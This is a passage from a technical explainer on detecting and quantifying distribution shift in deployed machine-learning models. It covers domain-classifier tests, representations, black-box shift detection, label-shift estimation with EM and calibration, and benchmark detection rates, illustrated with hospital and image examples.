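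Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost power. The analyst divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, so every record is used for both training and scoring. Because the classifiers share training data, the scores are no longer independent and the coin-flip calculation does not apply. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) gives a cross-fitted test that is valid if the training procedure is stable, which roughly means that replacing one record hardly changes the classifier. The analyst can also train and score on all the data and get a valid p-value from a permutation test, but this requires retraining the classifier for each of, say, a thousand shuffles.

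Neither approach helps much if only a handful of target records have arrived. For this case, *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns only from the source data and keeps every target record for the test. It computes several scores for how unusual a record looks, such as its average distance to the nearest source records. A permutation test then checks whether the target batch's average scores differ from those of held-out source records. However, the scores cannot adapt to the particular way the target data differ.

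### Using the score instead of the accuracy

A domain classifier usually outputs a probability, but its accuracy depends only on whether that probability falls on the correct side of 0.5, so a prediction of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. The AUROC uses the full ranking of scores. Here it is the probability that a random target record gets a higher score than a random source record.

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) illustrates the difference between testing with accuracy and testing with AUROC, using two normal distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart. The best classifier puts its threshold midway between the means and has an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 0.64. With 100 held-out records from each batch, a test at level 0.05 has a power of about 85% using accuracy and 96% using AUROC. If the threshold is off by one standard deviation, the power of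 the accuracy test falls to about 50%, and if it is off by two, to under 10%. The power of the AUROC test stays at 96% because moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

Their own test ranks each target record's score among the scores of held-out source records. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely however bad the classifier is, so a KS test on the ranks gives a valid p-value. One version uses a fresh set of source records for every target record, which is easy with a simulator but hard with patients. Another version needs no more data than the ordinary test. A poor classifier can still make the test useless. If the scores depend only on a feature that did not shift, the power is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

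### What theory says about power

Kim and colleagues proved that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by a fixed margin, the power of the test approaches 100% as the data grow, regardless of the classifier or the number of features. This guarantee is weak for a monitor, which uses small windows of data and may need to detect slight shifts, so they also analyzed a case in which the accuracy approaches chance. In this case, the two distributions are normal and differ only in their means, and the number of features grows with the number of records. They compared linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with a straight boundary, with Hotelling's test, which compares the two mean vectors directly.

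The classifier test needs about 1.8 times as much data as Hotelling's test for the same power (a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or 0.564). Splitting the data in half accounts for a factor of 1.4, and reducing each score to right or wrong accounts for a factor of 1.25. Using the AUROC would reduce the second factor to about 1.02.

Researchers have cited this result both to defend classifier tests and to warn against them. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test if data are limited and the analyst can say what change to look for. A hospital worried about its fever rate should therefore compare fever rates directly. Kim and colleagues recommend a classifier if the data are abundant and highly structured, like images, and nobody can specify the change.

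### Finding out what changed

When a kernel test detects a shift, it usually gives the analyst only one number. A domain classifier also scores each record, so the analyst can rank the records from most to least target-like. Rabanser and colleagues applied this to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose original training and test sets were supposed to come from one distribution. Their tests detected a shift, and many of the most test-like images showed the digit 6. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift did not harm the digit classifier, but its cause would have been hard to find without the ranking.

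The classifier's internal workings can also help show where the distributions differ. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a small network to separate positive from negative facial expressions, its weights were concentrated on the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. However, a significant accuracy establishes only that the distributions differ somewhere, which may not include a particular kind of patient, even one at the top of the ranking. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) addresses this by testing whether the estimated probability of the target tag at a given point differs from the overall share of target records.

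The scores also yield *density ratios*, which state how much more common a kind of record has become. If η is the probability that a record comes from the target batch and the batches are equal in size, then

*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = η/(1 − η)

In the fever example, 244 of the 444 patients with a fever come from the target batch, so η is 0.55 and the ratio η/(1 − η) is 1.22. For batches of unequal size, one multiplies this ratio by the number of source records divided by the number of target records.

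Density ratios can be used to estimate performance without target labels. In the covariate shift that doubled fevers, the ratio is 2 for patients with a fever and 0.75 for the others. The screening model was right for 30% of source patients with a fever and 95% of those without. Weighting the source patients by the ratios gives

0.2 × 2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 95% = 69%

which is exactly the accuracy after the shift. But the calculation assumes that the risk of sepsis given fever has not changed. In the concept shift, all ratios are 1, so the estimate remains at 82% while the true accuracy is 78%. The method also needs accurate probabilities, whereas a ranking only needs the right order.

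### Trivial cues

A domain classifier uses whatever separates the batches most easily. If the records contain an admission date, the classifier will separate January from July perfectly, because the dates define the two windows. A new file format, a renumbered ward or a different code for missing values can have the same effect.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem when they used two-sample tests to judge image generators. On raw pixels, the tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard-like patterns. The tests became informative only when run on features from a network trained on natural photographs.

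When a change in file format causes an alarm, the data really have changed, so the alarm is not false. The greater danger is that the format change hides other changes, because once the classifier is right 100% of the time, a change in the patients cannot raise its accuracy. The analyst should therefore check which features the classifier relies on, remove those that merely identify the batch, and train it again. Choosing which features to remove takes judgement, since stronger image compression may look like a technical detail and still lower the monitored model's accuracy.

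### What each representation leaves out

A representation is a function φ that turns each record into a list of numbers. If source and target records differ in distribution but their representations do not, no test on φ(*x*) can raise alarms more often than its false-alarm rate, even with unlimited data. This can happen whenever φ maps different records to the same numbers, as any useful summary does. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct. They conjecture that these cases are very rare unless an adversary creates them, but whether that holds depends on what the representation leaves out.

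Because real tests have limited data, a representation can help them, but only by removing variation unrelated to the shift. No representation can make two distributions easier for an ideal classifier to separate.

*Raw features* leave out nothing, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. Most are irrelevant to any given shift, and kernel tests lose power as irrelevant features are added. Raw features also preserve every trivial cue. Analysts often shrink images to save memory, which is also a choice of representation. When Koch and colleagues reduced the retinal images from 512 to 96 pixels a side, the detection rate for a change in image quality with 200 test images fell from 96% to 66%.

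*Principal components* are the directions in which the source data vary most. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 of them, which explained about 80% of the variance in a set of small colour photographs. A test that sees only these components can't detect a shift confined to the remaining directions. For example, suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature in the ear and on the forehead. Both readings have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, and their correlation is 0.9. The first component is proportional to their sum and contains 95% of the variance, so the analyst keeps it and discards the second, which is proportional to their difference. If new thermometers read 0.3 scaled units higher in the ear and 0.3 lower on the forehead, the difference moves by 1.3 standard deviations but the sum stays the same, so the test misses the shift.

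But components can also reveal shifts that tests on single features miss. In the earlier example, fever and low blood pressure stopped occurring together, but each sign remained at 20%. The first component is again proportional to the sum of the two signs, so its distribution changes as the share of patients with exactly one sign rises from 10% to 32%.

*Autoencoders* are neural networks that compress a record into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Training minimises the reconstruction error on source data, so the network keeps what takes up much of an image and may drop a lesion a few pixels wide. Guan and colleagues note that a marked increase in this error on target data can indicate a shift. Training is not essential, since kernel tests in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues worked best on the output of an autoencoder with random weights.

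*Embeddings from the monitored model* are the values computed by one of its inner layers. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) trains a classifier on source satellite images, then runs KS, MMD and two other tests on its embeddings. Such tests focus on what the model has learned to use, which should reduce alarms about harmless shifts, but they cannot detect changes in anything the model ignores.

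The fever model does not use blood pressure, so its embeddings are identical before and after the shift, when the two signs no longer usually occur together, although the overlap of the full records is 78%. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 38% for patients with both signs and 6% for those with a fever alone. Before the shift, 30% of feverish patients have sepsis, as the model predicts. Afterwards 12% do, because most of them now have normal blood pressure. A test on the full records can detect this as a covariate shift. In the model's embeddings it is a concept shift, which no test can detect without labels.

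The reference data should not be the model's own training data. A network may respond differently to cases it has memorised than to new cases from the same distribution, and that difference would cause a false positive in a sensitive test. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their representations on training data and compared the target data with a separate validation set.

*Embeddings from a general pretrained model* include features that the monitored model does not use, so they can reveal the change in blood pressure if blood pressure is one of the encoder's inputs. They also reflect more changes that do not affect the monitored model. The pretraining determines which features they miss. For example, an encoder trained on everyday photographs may not capture the fine details of a retina. If the supplier updates the encoder, the analyst must recompute the reference embeddings, or the update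 will look like a shift.

### Tests on foundation-model embeddings

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. *Reproducibility of digital pathology features* compared embeddings of tissue slides from several such models, using MMD among other distances. For the model H-optimus-0, the median MMD was 0.013 between related slides and 0.024 between unrelated ones. For UNI, the medians were 0.016 and 0.025. Permutation tests gave p-values below 0.001 for both models. But the middle halves of the distributions overlap widely. With H-optimus-0, they range from 0.004 to 0.031 for related slides and from 0.014 to 0.038 for unrelated ones. Related slides are therefore closer on average, but the distance between a single pair is often not enough to tell whether the slides are related.

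For text, *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) ran the same drift detector on embeddings and on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. The score averages the share of drifts located in time and the share of normal dialogues without an alarm, so 0.5 is no better than a trivial rule. It rose from 0.581 with TF-IDF to 0.715 with embeddings (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.064 to 0.202). Even so, the detector raised an alarm in 35% of the 84 dialogues without a drift.

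The choice of reference mattered more than the representation. When the detector compared messages with earlier ones in the same dialogue, rather than with a collection of normal messages, it scored 0.44 with either representation and raised an alarm in almost every dialogue. The gain from embeddings is fragile. When the researchers tuned the detector on the 40 official training dialogues, only seven of which had no drift, it scored 0.486 on the official test set.

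Text embeddings can also help detect changes that can't be seen in any single message. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) deals with users who try to copy a language model by sending it many queries. Each query is plausible, so the detector compares the embeddings of a whole window of queries with those of normal traffic. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applies the same idea to cough recordings. It passes them through VGGish, a pretrained audio network, and computes the MMD between each later batch and the development data.

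For hospital records, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* compared random projections, two kinds of principal components and the outputs of a classifier trained on the source data. It tested them on artificial shifts, such as added noise and swapped features, and selected the classifier's outputs with an MMD test. This approach is practical, but it favours the representation that works best on the artificial shifts, and real shifts may look different.

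A monitor can also use several representations at once. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a system for chest X-rays that merges image metadata, predicted probabilities and image features from an autoencoder into a single drift measure. The merged measure can detect some shifts that any one of these would miss. The separate results are still worth keeping, because the merged measure cannot distinguish a change confined to the metadata, which suggests new equipment or software, from a change in the image features alone, which may come from the patients.

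## What do the model's own predictions reveal about a shift?

The predicted probabilities that CheXstray collects can also serve as a representation on their own. A pneumonia model outputs only one number per X-ray, but under label shift, these numbers are enough to tell whether the disease has become more common, and by how much.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia from X-rays, trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. *Black-box shift detection* applies this reasoning by using a two-sample test to compare the model's predictions on the source and target batches. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also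 works for a commercial model whose inner layers are secret.

### Why the predictions change when the outcome frequencies do

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The shift is a label shift.
- Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The model's confusion matrix is invertible.

Each entry *C*ᵢⱼ of the *confusion matrix* *C* is the probability that the model predicts class *i* for a case whose true class is *j*. For a model that flags a disease, the matrix contains the *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients flagged) and the *false-positive rate* (the share of healthy patients flagged).

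Let *ŷ* be the model's prediction for input *x*. Because the model is fixed, *ŷ* depends on the patient only through *x*. Under label shift, *x* has the same distribution within each class in source and target, so *ŷ* does too, and the same matrix *C* describes both. Adding up over the true classes gives the frequency of each prediction:

*P*(*ŷ* = *i*) = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *P*(*y* = *j*)  and  *Q*(*ŷ* = *i*) = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *Q*(*y* = *j*)

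Subtracting one from the other gives

*Q*(*ŷ* = *i*) − *P*(*ŷ* = *i*) = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ [*Q*(*y* = *j*) − *P*(*y* = *j*)]

If the outcome frequencies are the same, every bracket is zero, so the predictions have the same distribution. Conversely, if the predictions have the same distribution, the left side is zero for every *i*. An invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, so every bracket must be zero. The outcome frequencies have therefore changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has.

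With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate. With more classes, invertibility can fail even if the model confuses only two of them. For example, if a model recognises pneumonia but does not distinguish viral from bacterial cases, its predictions stay the same when bacterial cases replace viral ones in equal numbers. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for the inputs, which is that the classes' input distributions must be linearly independent, so that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

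The equivalence concerns the true distributions, and a test on limited data can still miss a change. A better model makes the change easier to detect. If prevalence rises by 10 percentage points, the share of flagged patients rises by 7 points when the model's sensitivity is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.2, but by only 1 point when they are 0.6 and 0.5. Testing a decent model's predictions has a clear advantage over testing raw inputs, because the model was trained to separate the classes whose frequencies have changed. When Lipton and colleagues removed half the images of one handwritten digit from the source data, their test had more power than a kernel test on the pixels.

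Without label shift, a true alarm still means that the inputs have changed, because if the inputs had the same distribution in source and target, so would the predictions. The outcome frequencies, however, may be the same as before.

### Hard predictions and full probability vectors

The test can use *hard* predictions (the predicted classes) or *soft* predictions (the full vector of predicted probabilities). For hard predictions, a chi-squared test compares how often the model predicts each class. For soft predictions, Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on the predicted probability of each class and applied the Bonferroni correction.

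Hard predictions are useless for a class that the model never predicts. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a good model may never give anyone a probability above 50%, so it labels every patient healthy. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate are both zero, so the confusion matrix is not invertible. The average predicted probability may still be higher among sick patients than among healthy ones. Lipton and colleagues also define a soft confusion matrix, in which entry *ij* is the average probability the model gives to class *i* for cases of class *j*. If even this matrix is not invertible, the analyst can merge the classes that the model confuses and estimate the frequencies of the rest.

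Soft predictions can also reveal shifts that do not change any predicted class. If the threshold is 0.5 and a new scanner lowers the scores of all flagged patients from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still flags the same patients, but a KS test on the scores will easily detect the difference.

### From flagged cases to prevalence

The same equation gives an estimate of the new class frequencies. The analyst measures *C* on labelled source data, counts the predictions in the target batch and solves for the unknown frequencies. In matrix form, as in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), the vector of new class frequencies is *C*⁻¹ times the vector of prediction frequencies. For a single disease, the equation is

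flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

which we can rearrange to

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, and 10% of source patients have the disease. The model flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of source patients. After deployment, it flags 41% of patients, so the estimated prevalence is (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 30%. The estimated prevalence has tripled while the flagged share has risen by only about half, because two thirds of the original flags were false positives.

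Epidemiologists published a forerunner of this calculation in 1966, for screening tests. Lipton and colleagues note that they learned of it only after submitting their paper. Their contribution was to prove error bounds and to apply the method to inputs with far more dimensions than the labels.

Under label shift, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay at their validated values, so the estimated prevalence also gives an estimate of performance. The share of flagged patients who are sick rises from 33% to 66%, and accuracy rises from 81% to 83%. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) simulated such shifts for a chest X-ray model by varying the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. Sensitivity and AUROC stayed constant, as expected, but the model became miscalibrated.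 As a result, all the tested methods that estimate performance from the model's confidence performed poorly, which is a good reason to check for label shift before trusting such an estimate.

### The same 41% from a new scanner

Now suppose that the prevalence is still 10% but the hospital has bought a new scanner, whose images make more healthy patients look ill. If the false-positive rate rises to about 0.356, the model flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.356 = 41% of patients. The formula still gives a prevalence of 30%, three times the true value, and more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

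The two explanations call for opposite responses. If there is an outbreak, 66% of flagged patients are sick, and the hospital should take the flags more seriously than before. If the scanner is the cause, 22% of flagged patients are sick and accuracy has fallen from 81% to 67%. If the hospital then raised its predicted risks to match the supposed outbreak, it would make its predictions worse. The count of flags can't distinguish the two cases, but the scanner's installation date might.

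### Small samples and the regularised estimator

Even if the label-shift assumption holds, the estimate can be imprecise. With 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 target patients, the 95% confidence interval for the prevalence in the outbreak runs from about 24% to 36%. The formula divides every error by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 1.4 points when the difference is 0.7 and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

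The formula can produce impossible values, such as an estimated prevalence of −7% when the model flags 15% of patients. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero. But under label shift, the true flagged share must lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, here between 20% and 90%. If a large batch gives a share well outside this range, something other than the prevalence must have changed.

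With many classes, the estimated confusion matrix may be close to non-invertible, and the errors can then become arbitrarily large. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore pull the estimate towards no shift. They work with the ratios *w*ⱼ = *Q*(*y* = *j*)/*P*(*y* = *j*), which all equal 1 when nothing has changed, and estimate the vector of deviations θ = *w* − 1. Their estimator chooses the θ that minimises

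‖*Ĉ*θ − *b̂*‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where *Ĉ* is the estimated matrix of joint probabilities of prediction and true class, *b̂* is the observed change in the prediction frequencies, and Δ is an upper bound on the error in *Ĉ*. The first term rewards agreement with the observed predictions and the second penalises large shifts. The penalty uses ‖θ‖ rather than its square, because the square would shrink large shifts too much.

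The second step sets *w* = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ discounts an uncertain estimate further. In the outbreak, the ratios are 3 for sick patients and 0.78 for healthy ones. Setting λ = ½ changes them to 2 and 0.89, and the estimated prevalence becomes 20%, halfway between the old value and the unregularised estimate.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues designed this mainly for retraining a classifier on reweighted data, where very wrong weights do more harm than overly cautious ones. Caution is a bigger problem for a monitor, because an estimate that leans towards no shift will understate a real outbreak, especially in its first days, when data are scarce. For shifts that occur only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of correcting the model only after a test has detected a shift.

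### Maximum likelihood

A second family of estimators uses the predicted probability for each individual patient instead of the total number of flags. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, introduced the standard procedure, which applies a general algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Take the source class frequencies as the first estimate.
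2. For each target patient, multiply the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of its estimated frequency to its source frequency, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Average these revised probabilities over all target patients to get a new estimate of the class frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the model predicts the disease probabilities from the example's source population, 33.3% for a flagged patient and 1.4% for an unflagged one. When 41% of patients are flagged, the first round averages these predictions to 0.41 × 33.3% + 0.59 × 1.4% = 14.5%. The next rounds give 18.9%, 22.7% and 25.4%, and the estimate settles at 30%, the same as before. If the shift is instead a covariate shift that leaves the risks of flagged and unflagged patients unchanged, the correct prevalence is the first value, 14.5%, because it averages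 the original predictions over the new patients.

The procedure finds the class frequencies under which the target data are most probable. It maximises

Σₖ log Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *P*(*y* = *j*|*x*ₖ)

over the ratios *w*ⱼ, where *x*ₖ is the *k*-th target input. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave. It therefore has no inferior local peaks in which the algorithm could get stuck.

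### Why the likelihood approach needs calibration

The formula contains the true probabilities *P*(*y* = *j*|*x*), but the analyst has to substitute the model's predictions. If the model is overconfident, this can heavily bias the maximum likelihood estimate. It doesn't affect the confusion-matrix estimator, which only counts how often the model makes each prediction. Suppose the model gives flagged patients a risk of 50% and the others a risk of 2%, while the true risks are still 33.3% and 1.4%. On source data, where 27% of patients are flagged and there is no shift, EM estimates a prevalence of 24% instead of 10%.

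Alexandari and colleagues remove this false shift by using the model's average prediction on source data (15% here) as the source frequency in step 2. EM then detects no shift when there is none. But when 41% of patients are flagged, it estimates that the disease is 2.3 times as common as before, when the correct ratio is 3, so the model's probabilities also need correcting.

The most common correction for neural networks, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw class scores by one constant fitted on held-out source data. This makes the predictions less extreme, but it can leave the average probability of a class too high or too low. *Bias-corrected temperature scaling* also adds a separate constant to each class's score. Alexandari and colleagues compared the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on retinal images of diabetic patients. The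 table gives the median squared error of the estimated ratios for a severe shift on 8,000 photographs and for a rise in the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90% on 500 retinal images.

| Estimator | Photographs | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.0080 | 0.090 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.081 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.0002 | 0.023 |
| Soft confusion matrix, uncalibrated | 0.0009 | 0.104 |
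| Regularised soft confusion matrix, uncalibrated | 0.0009 | 0.036 |

Bias correction turned EM from the worst method on the photographs into the best. But when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%, calibrating on only 500 images made EM slightly worse, and for mild shifts among 100 classes of photographs, the regularised estimator was more accurate than EM with 10,000 images. All of these shifts were simulated by resampling, so the label-shift assumption held by construction. The same is true of many benchmarks in this literature, so the rankings are weak evidence of which estimator would work best with a new scanner.

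Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain why the likelihood approach does better. Both approaches summarise each input *x* by some quantity *z* and look for the ratios *w* that make the reweighted source distribution of *z* match its target distribution:

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *P*(*z*, *y* = *j*) = *Q*(*z*)

For the confusion-matrix estimator, *z* is the predicted class, and the analyst solves the equations directly. For maximum likelihood, *z* is the whole vector of probabilities, and the analyst minimises a distance between the two sides. To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on probabilities derived from the confusion matrix, much like the example above, where all flagged patients share one risk and all unflagged patients share another. It then did about as well as the confusion-matrix estimator. Maximum likelihood's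 two- to tenfold reduction in mean squared error therefore comes from the finer information in the probabilities, not from the likelihood. Patients with predicted risks of 95% and 55% both count as flagged, but the first is much stronger evidence of an outbreak.

They also proved that maximum likelihood converges to the correct ratios if the soft confusion matrix is invertible and the model is strictly calibrated, meaning that among all cases given the same probability vector, the classes occur with exactly those frequencies. Their error bound has one term that shrinks as the target batch grows and another, reflecting miscalibration, that does not. A hospital with well-calibrated probabilities should therefore use maximum likelihood. If a vendor's model outputs only flags, or if there are too few labelled cases to calibrate it, the confusion matrix is the safer choice.

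*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports consistently lower errors than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether or not the model is well calibrated. Both are small, clean image sets, so the result needs confirmation on messier data.

### When label shift is plausible and how it fails

Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs. Pneumonia, for example, causes the signs seen on a chest X-ray. During an outbreak more people have pneumonia, but those signs look much the same as before. Label shift is less plausible when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts heart attacks from smoking and diet. If more people take up smoking, heart attacks become more common, but the people who have them are also more likely to be smokers than before. Lipton and colleagues add that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable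 affects both inputs and outcome.

Label shift also arises from the way researchers collect training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* calls this even more common than a real change in prevalence. For example, a study may recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers even though the disease is rare in the clinic. But the label shift assumption holds only if the volunteers resemble the clinic's healthy patients, many of whom came because they felt ill.

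The following table applies the formula to the example model in five situations, only the first of which is a label shift. The source prevalence is 10% throughout.

| What happened | True prevalence | Flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| New scanner, false-positive rate 0.36 | 10% | 41% | 30% |
| Outbreak with milder cases, sensitivity 0.6 | 30% | 32% | 17% |
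| New disease in 20% of patients, half of them flagged | 10% | 33% | 19% |
| Doubled prevalence and clearer images, false-positive rate 0.11 | 20% | 27% | 10% |

*Changed severity within a class* often accompanies a real outbreak, because hospitals test more widely and find milder cases. The estimate then misses most of the increase, as the third row shows. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* divides each class into hidden subclasses and assumes that only their frequencies change, so the frequencies of mild and severe cases can change separately. The method helps if the source data already contained mild cases.

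*New classes* violate the second assumption. A model that was not trained on the new disease must still classify its carriers as either sick or healthy, so the estimate of 19% matches neither the prevalence of the old disease (10%) nor that of both diseases together (30%).

*Changed acquisition* can cause an alarm when the prevalence is constant, as in the second row, or hide a change in prevalence. In the last row, the prevalence doubles, but the clearer images reduce false positives just enough to keep the flagged share at 27%. A test on hard predictions therefore detects this shift no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

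Small violations of the label shift assumption also matter. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) simulates five classes of points in a plane and builds prediction sets that should contain the true class 90% of the time. The sets achieve this coverage under label shift. But when the variance within each class grows by 20%, coverage falls below 90% at every sample size, even if the method uses the true class frequencies.

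### Testing the assumption

Unlabelled data cannot confirm label shift, as *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out, but they can sometimes refute it. Under label shift, the target data must be a mixture of the source classes in different proportions. If no mixture fits, the label shift assumption is false. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) builds a test on this idea, and Lipton and colleagues propose a kernel version that reweights the source records by the estimated ratios and computes the MMD between them and the target records.

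The number of flagged patients is too coarse a measure for such a test, because any share between 20% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence. Suppose instead that the model sorts patients into low, medium and high risk, and flags those at medium or high risk.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick source patients | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Healthy source patients | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Target during an outbreak (prevalence 30%) | 59% | 19.5% | 21.5% |
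| Target with a new scanner (prevalence 10%) | 59% | 30.5% | 10.5% |

The model flags 41% of target patients in both cases. But if the scanner's extra false positives all fall in the medium-risk group, no mixture of sick and healthy source patients can reproduce the proportions in the risk groups. The 59% at low risk would imply a prevalence of 30%, while the 10.5% at high risk would imply 10%. With 1,000 patients, a test would easily detect this contradiction.

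However, the test would miss a scanner that changed the scores slightly differently. If the scanner gave 17% of healthy patients a high score and 18% a medium one, the target shares would match those of the outbreak. *Quantification under prior probability shift* acknowledges that data can fit a mixture perfectly even when label shift is false. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence for the estimated prevalence, although a rejection is strong evidence against it.

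### Weaker assumptions

Recent work tries to relax the label-shift assumption instead of testing it. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the probability of disease to change differently for patients who differ in some feature, such as age. Only the distribution of the remaining features, given disease and age, has to stay the same. If an outbreak mainly affects old people, the typical patient with the disease is older than before, so the ordinary label-shift assumption fails. It still holds within each age group, and with a few broad groups the analyst can apply the confusion-matrix formula to each one separately. However, each group has fewer patients and needs its own sensitivity and false-positive rate.

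*Factorizable joint shift* goes further and covers both label shift and covariate shift. It assumes that

*q*(*x*, *y*)/*p*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) *h*(*y*)

for some functions *g* and *h*. Label shift is the case in which *g* is constant, and covariate shift the case in which *h* is. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) motivates such a model by noting that unchanged input distributions within each class may be too strong an assumption, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the theory, together with the EM algorithm, from a fixed set of classes to general outcomes.

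But this much freedom makes the prevalence impossible to estimate from unlabelled data alone. For any positive function *h*, setting *g*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/Σⱼ *p*(*x*, *j*)*h*(*j*) reproduces the target input distribution exactly. A flagged share of 41% is then compatible with any prevalence strictly between 0 and 100%, so the analyst needs another assumption or some labels.

When labels are available from both source and target, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) can test directly whether the inputs within each class have changed. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers the more common case where target labels arrive slowly, one at a time. The analyst proposes a correction, perhaps from knowledge of the outbreak, then checks it against each new outcome. The procedure can confirm that the correction is consistent with the outcomes, but it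 does not estimate the size of the shift.

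## How sensitive are shift tests on benchmarks?

For images and long records, no simple formula gives the power of a shift test, so researchers measure it by experiment. They alter part of a data set in a known way and run the test repeatedly on random samples. The share of runs that raise an alarm, called the detection rate, estimates the test's power against that alteration.

### The benchmark that set the pattern

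Many later comparisons follow the design of Rabanser and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2018 and then at NeurIPS in 2019. They used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and tested 10 to 10,000 target images against source images at a significance level of 0.05. They simulated shifts by adding random noise; rotating, moving and enlarging images; removing images of one class; and making adversarial changes, which are tiny changes computed to make a classifier err. They used three strengths of noise and geometric changes, and most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The table gives the share of these simulated shifts that each test detected.

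| Test | 10 images | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 28% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 45% | 61% | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 32% | 55% | – |

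The best-performing test, KS on softmax outputs, is black-box shift detection with soft predictions. It did well even though most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts. The domain classifier did badly on small samples because it had to use half the images for training. With 10 images from each distribution, it would train on 10 of the 20 and have to classify at least 9 of the other 10 correctly to detect a shift.

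The 79% detection rate is an average over very different shifts, so it doesn't give the chance of detecting any particular one. With 10,000 images, the softmax test detected strong noise in every run, medium noise in 37% of runs, and weak noise in 10%. There were 30 runs at each noise level, so 10% means three alarms. A test at level 0.05 produces three or more false alarms in 30 runs about 19% of the time, so the test may have had no ability to detect weak noise.

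When images of one class were missing, the softmax test's detection rate was 40% with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. This is partly because some of these shifts are small. Removing a tenth of the zeros from MNIST lowers their share only from about 10% to 9.1%. Even a test that used the true labels to compare the share of zeros in two batches of 1,000 would detect this about 11% of the time. Averaged over versions of the shift that remove a tenth, half or all of the zeros, this ideal test would detect about 70% with 1,000 images and 86% with 10,000. The softmax test therefore loses some power compared with the ideal test, which would also miss some of these shifts.

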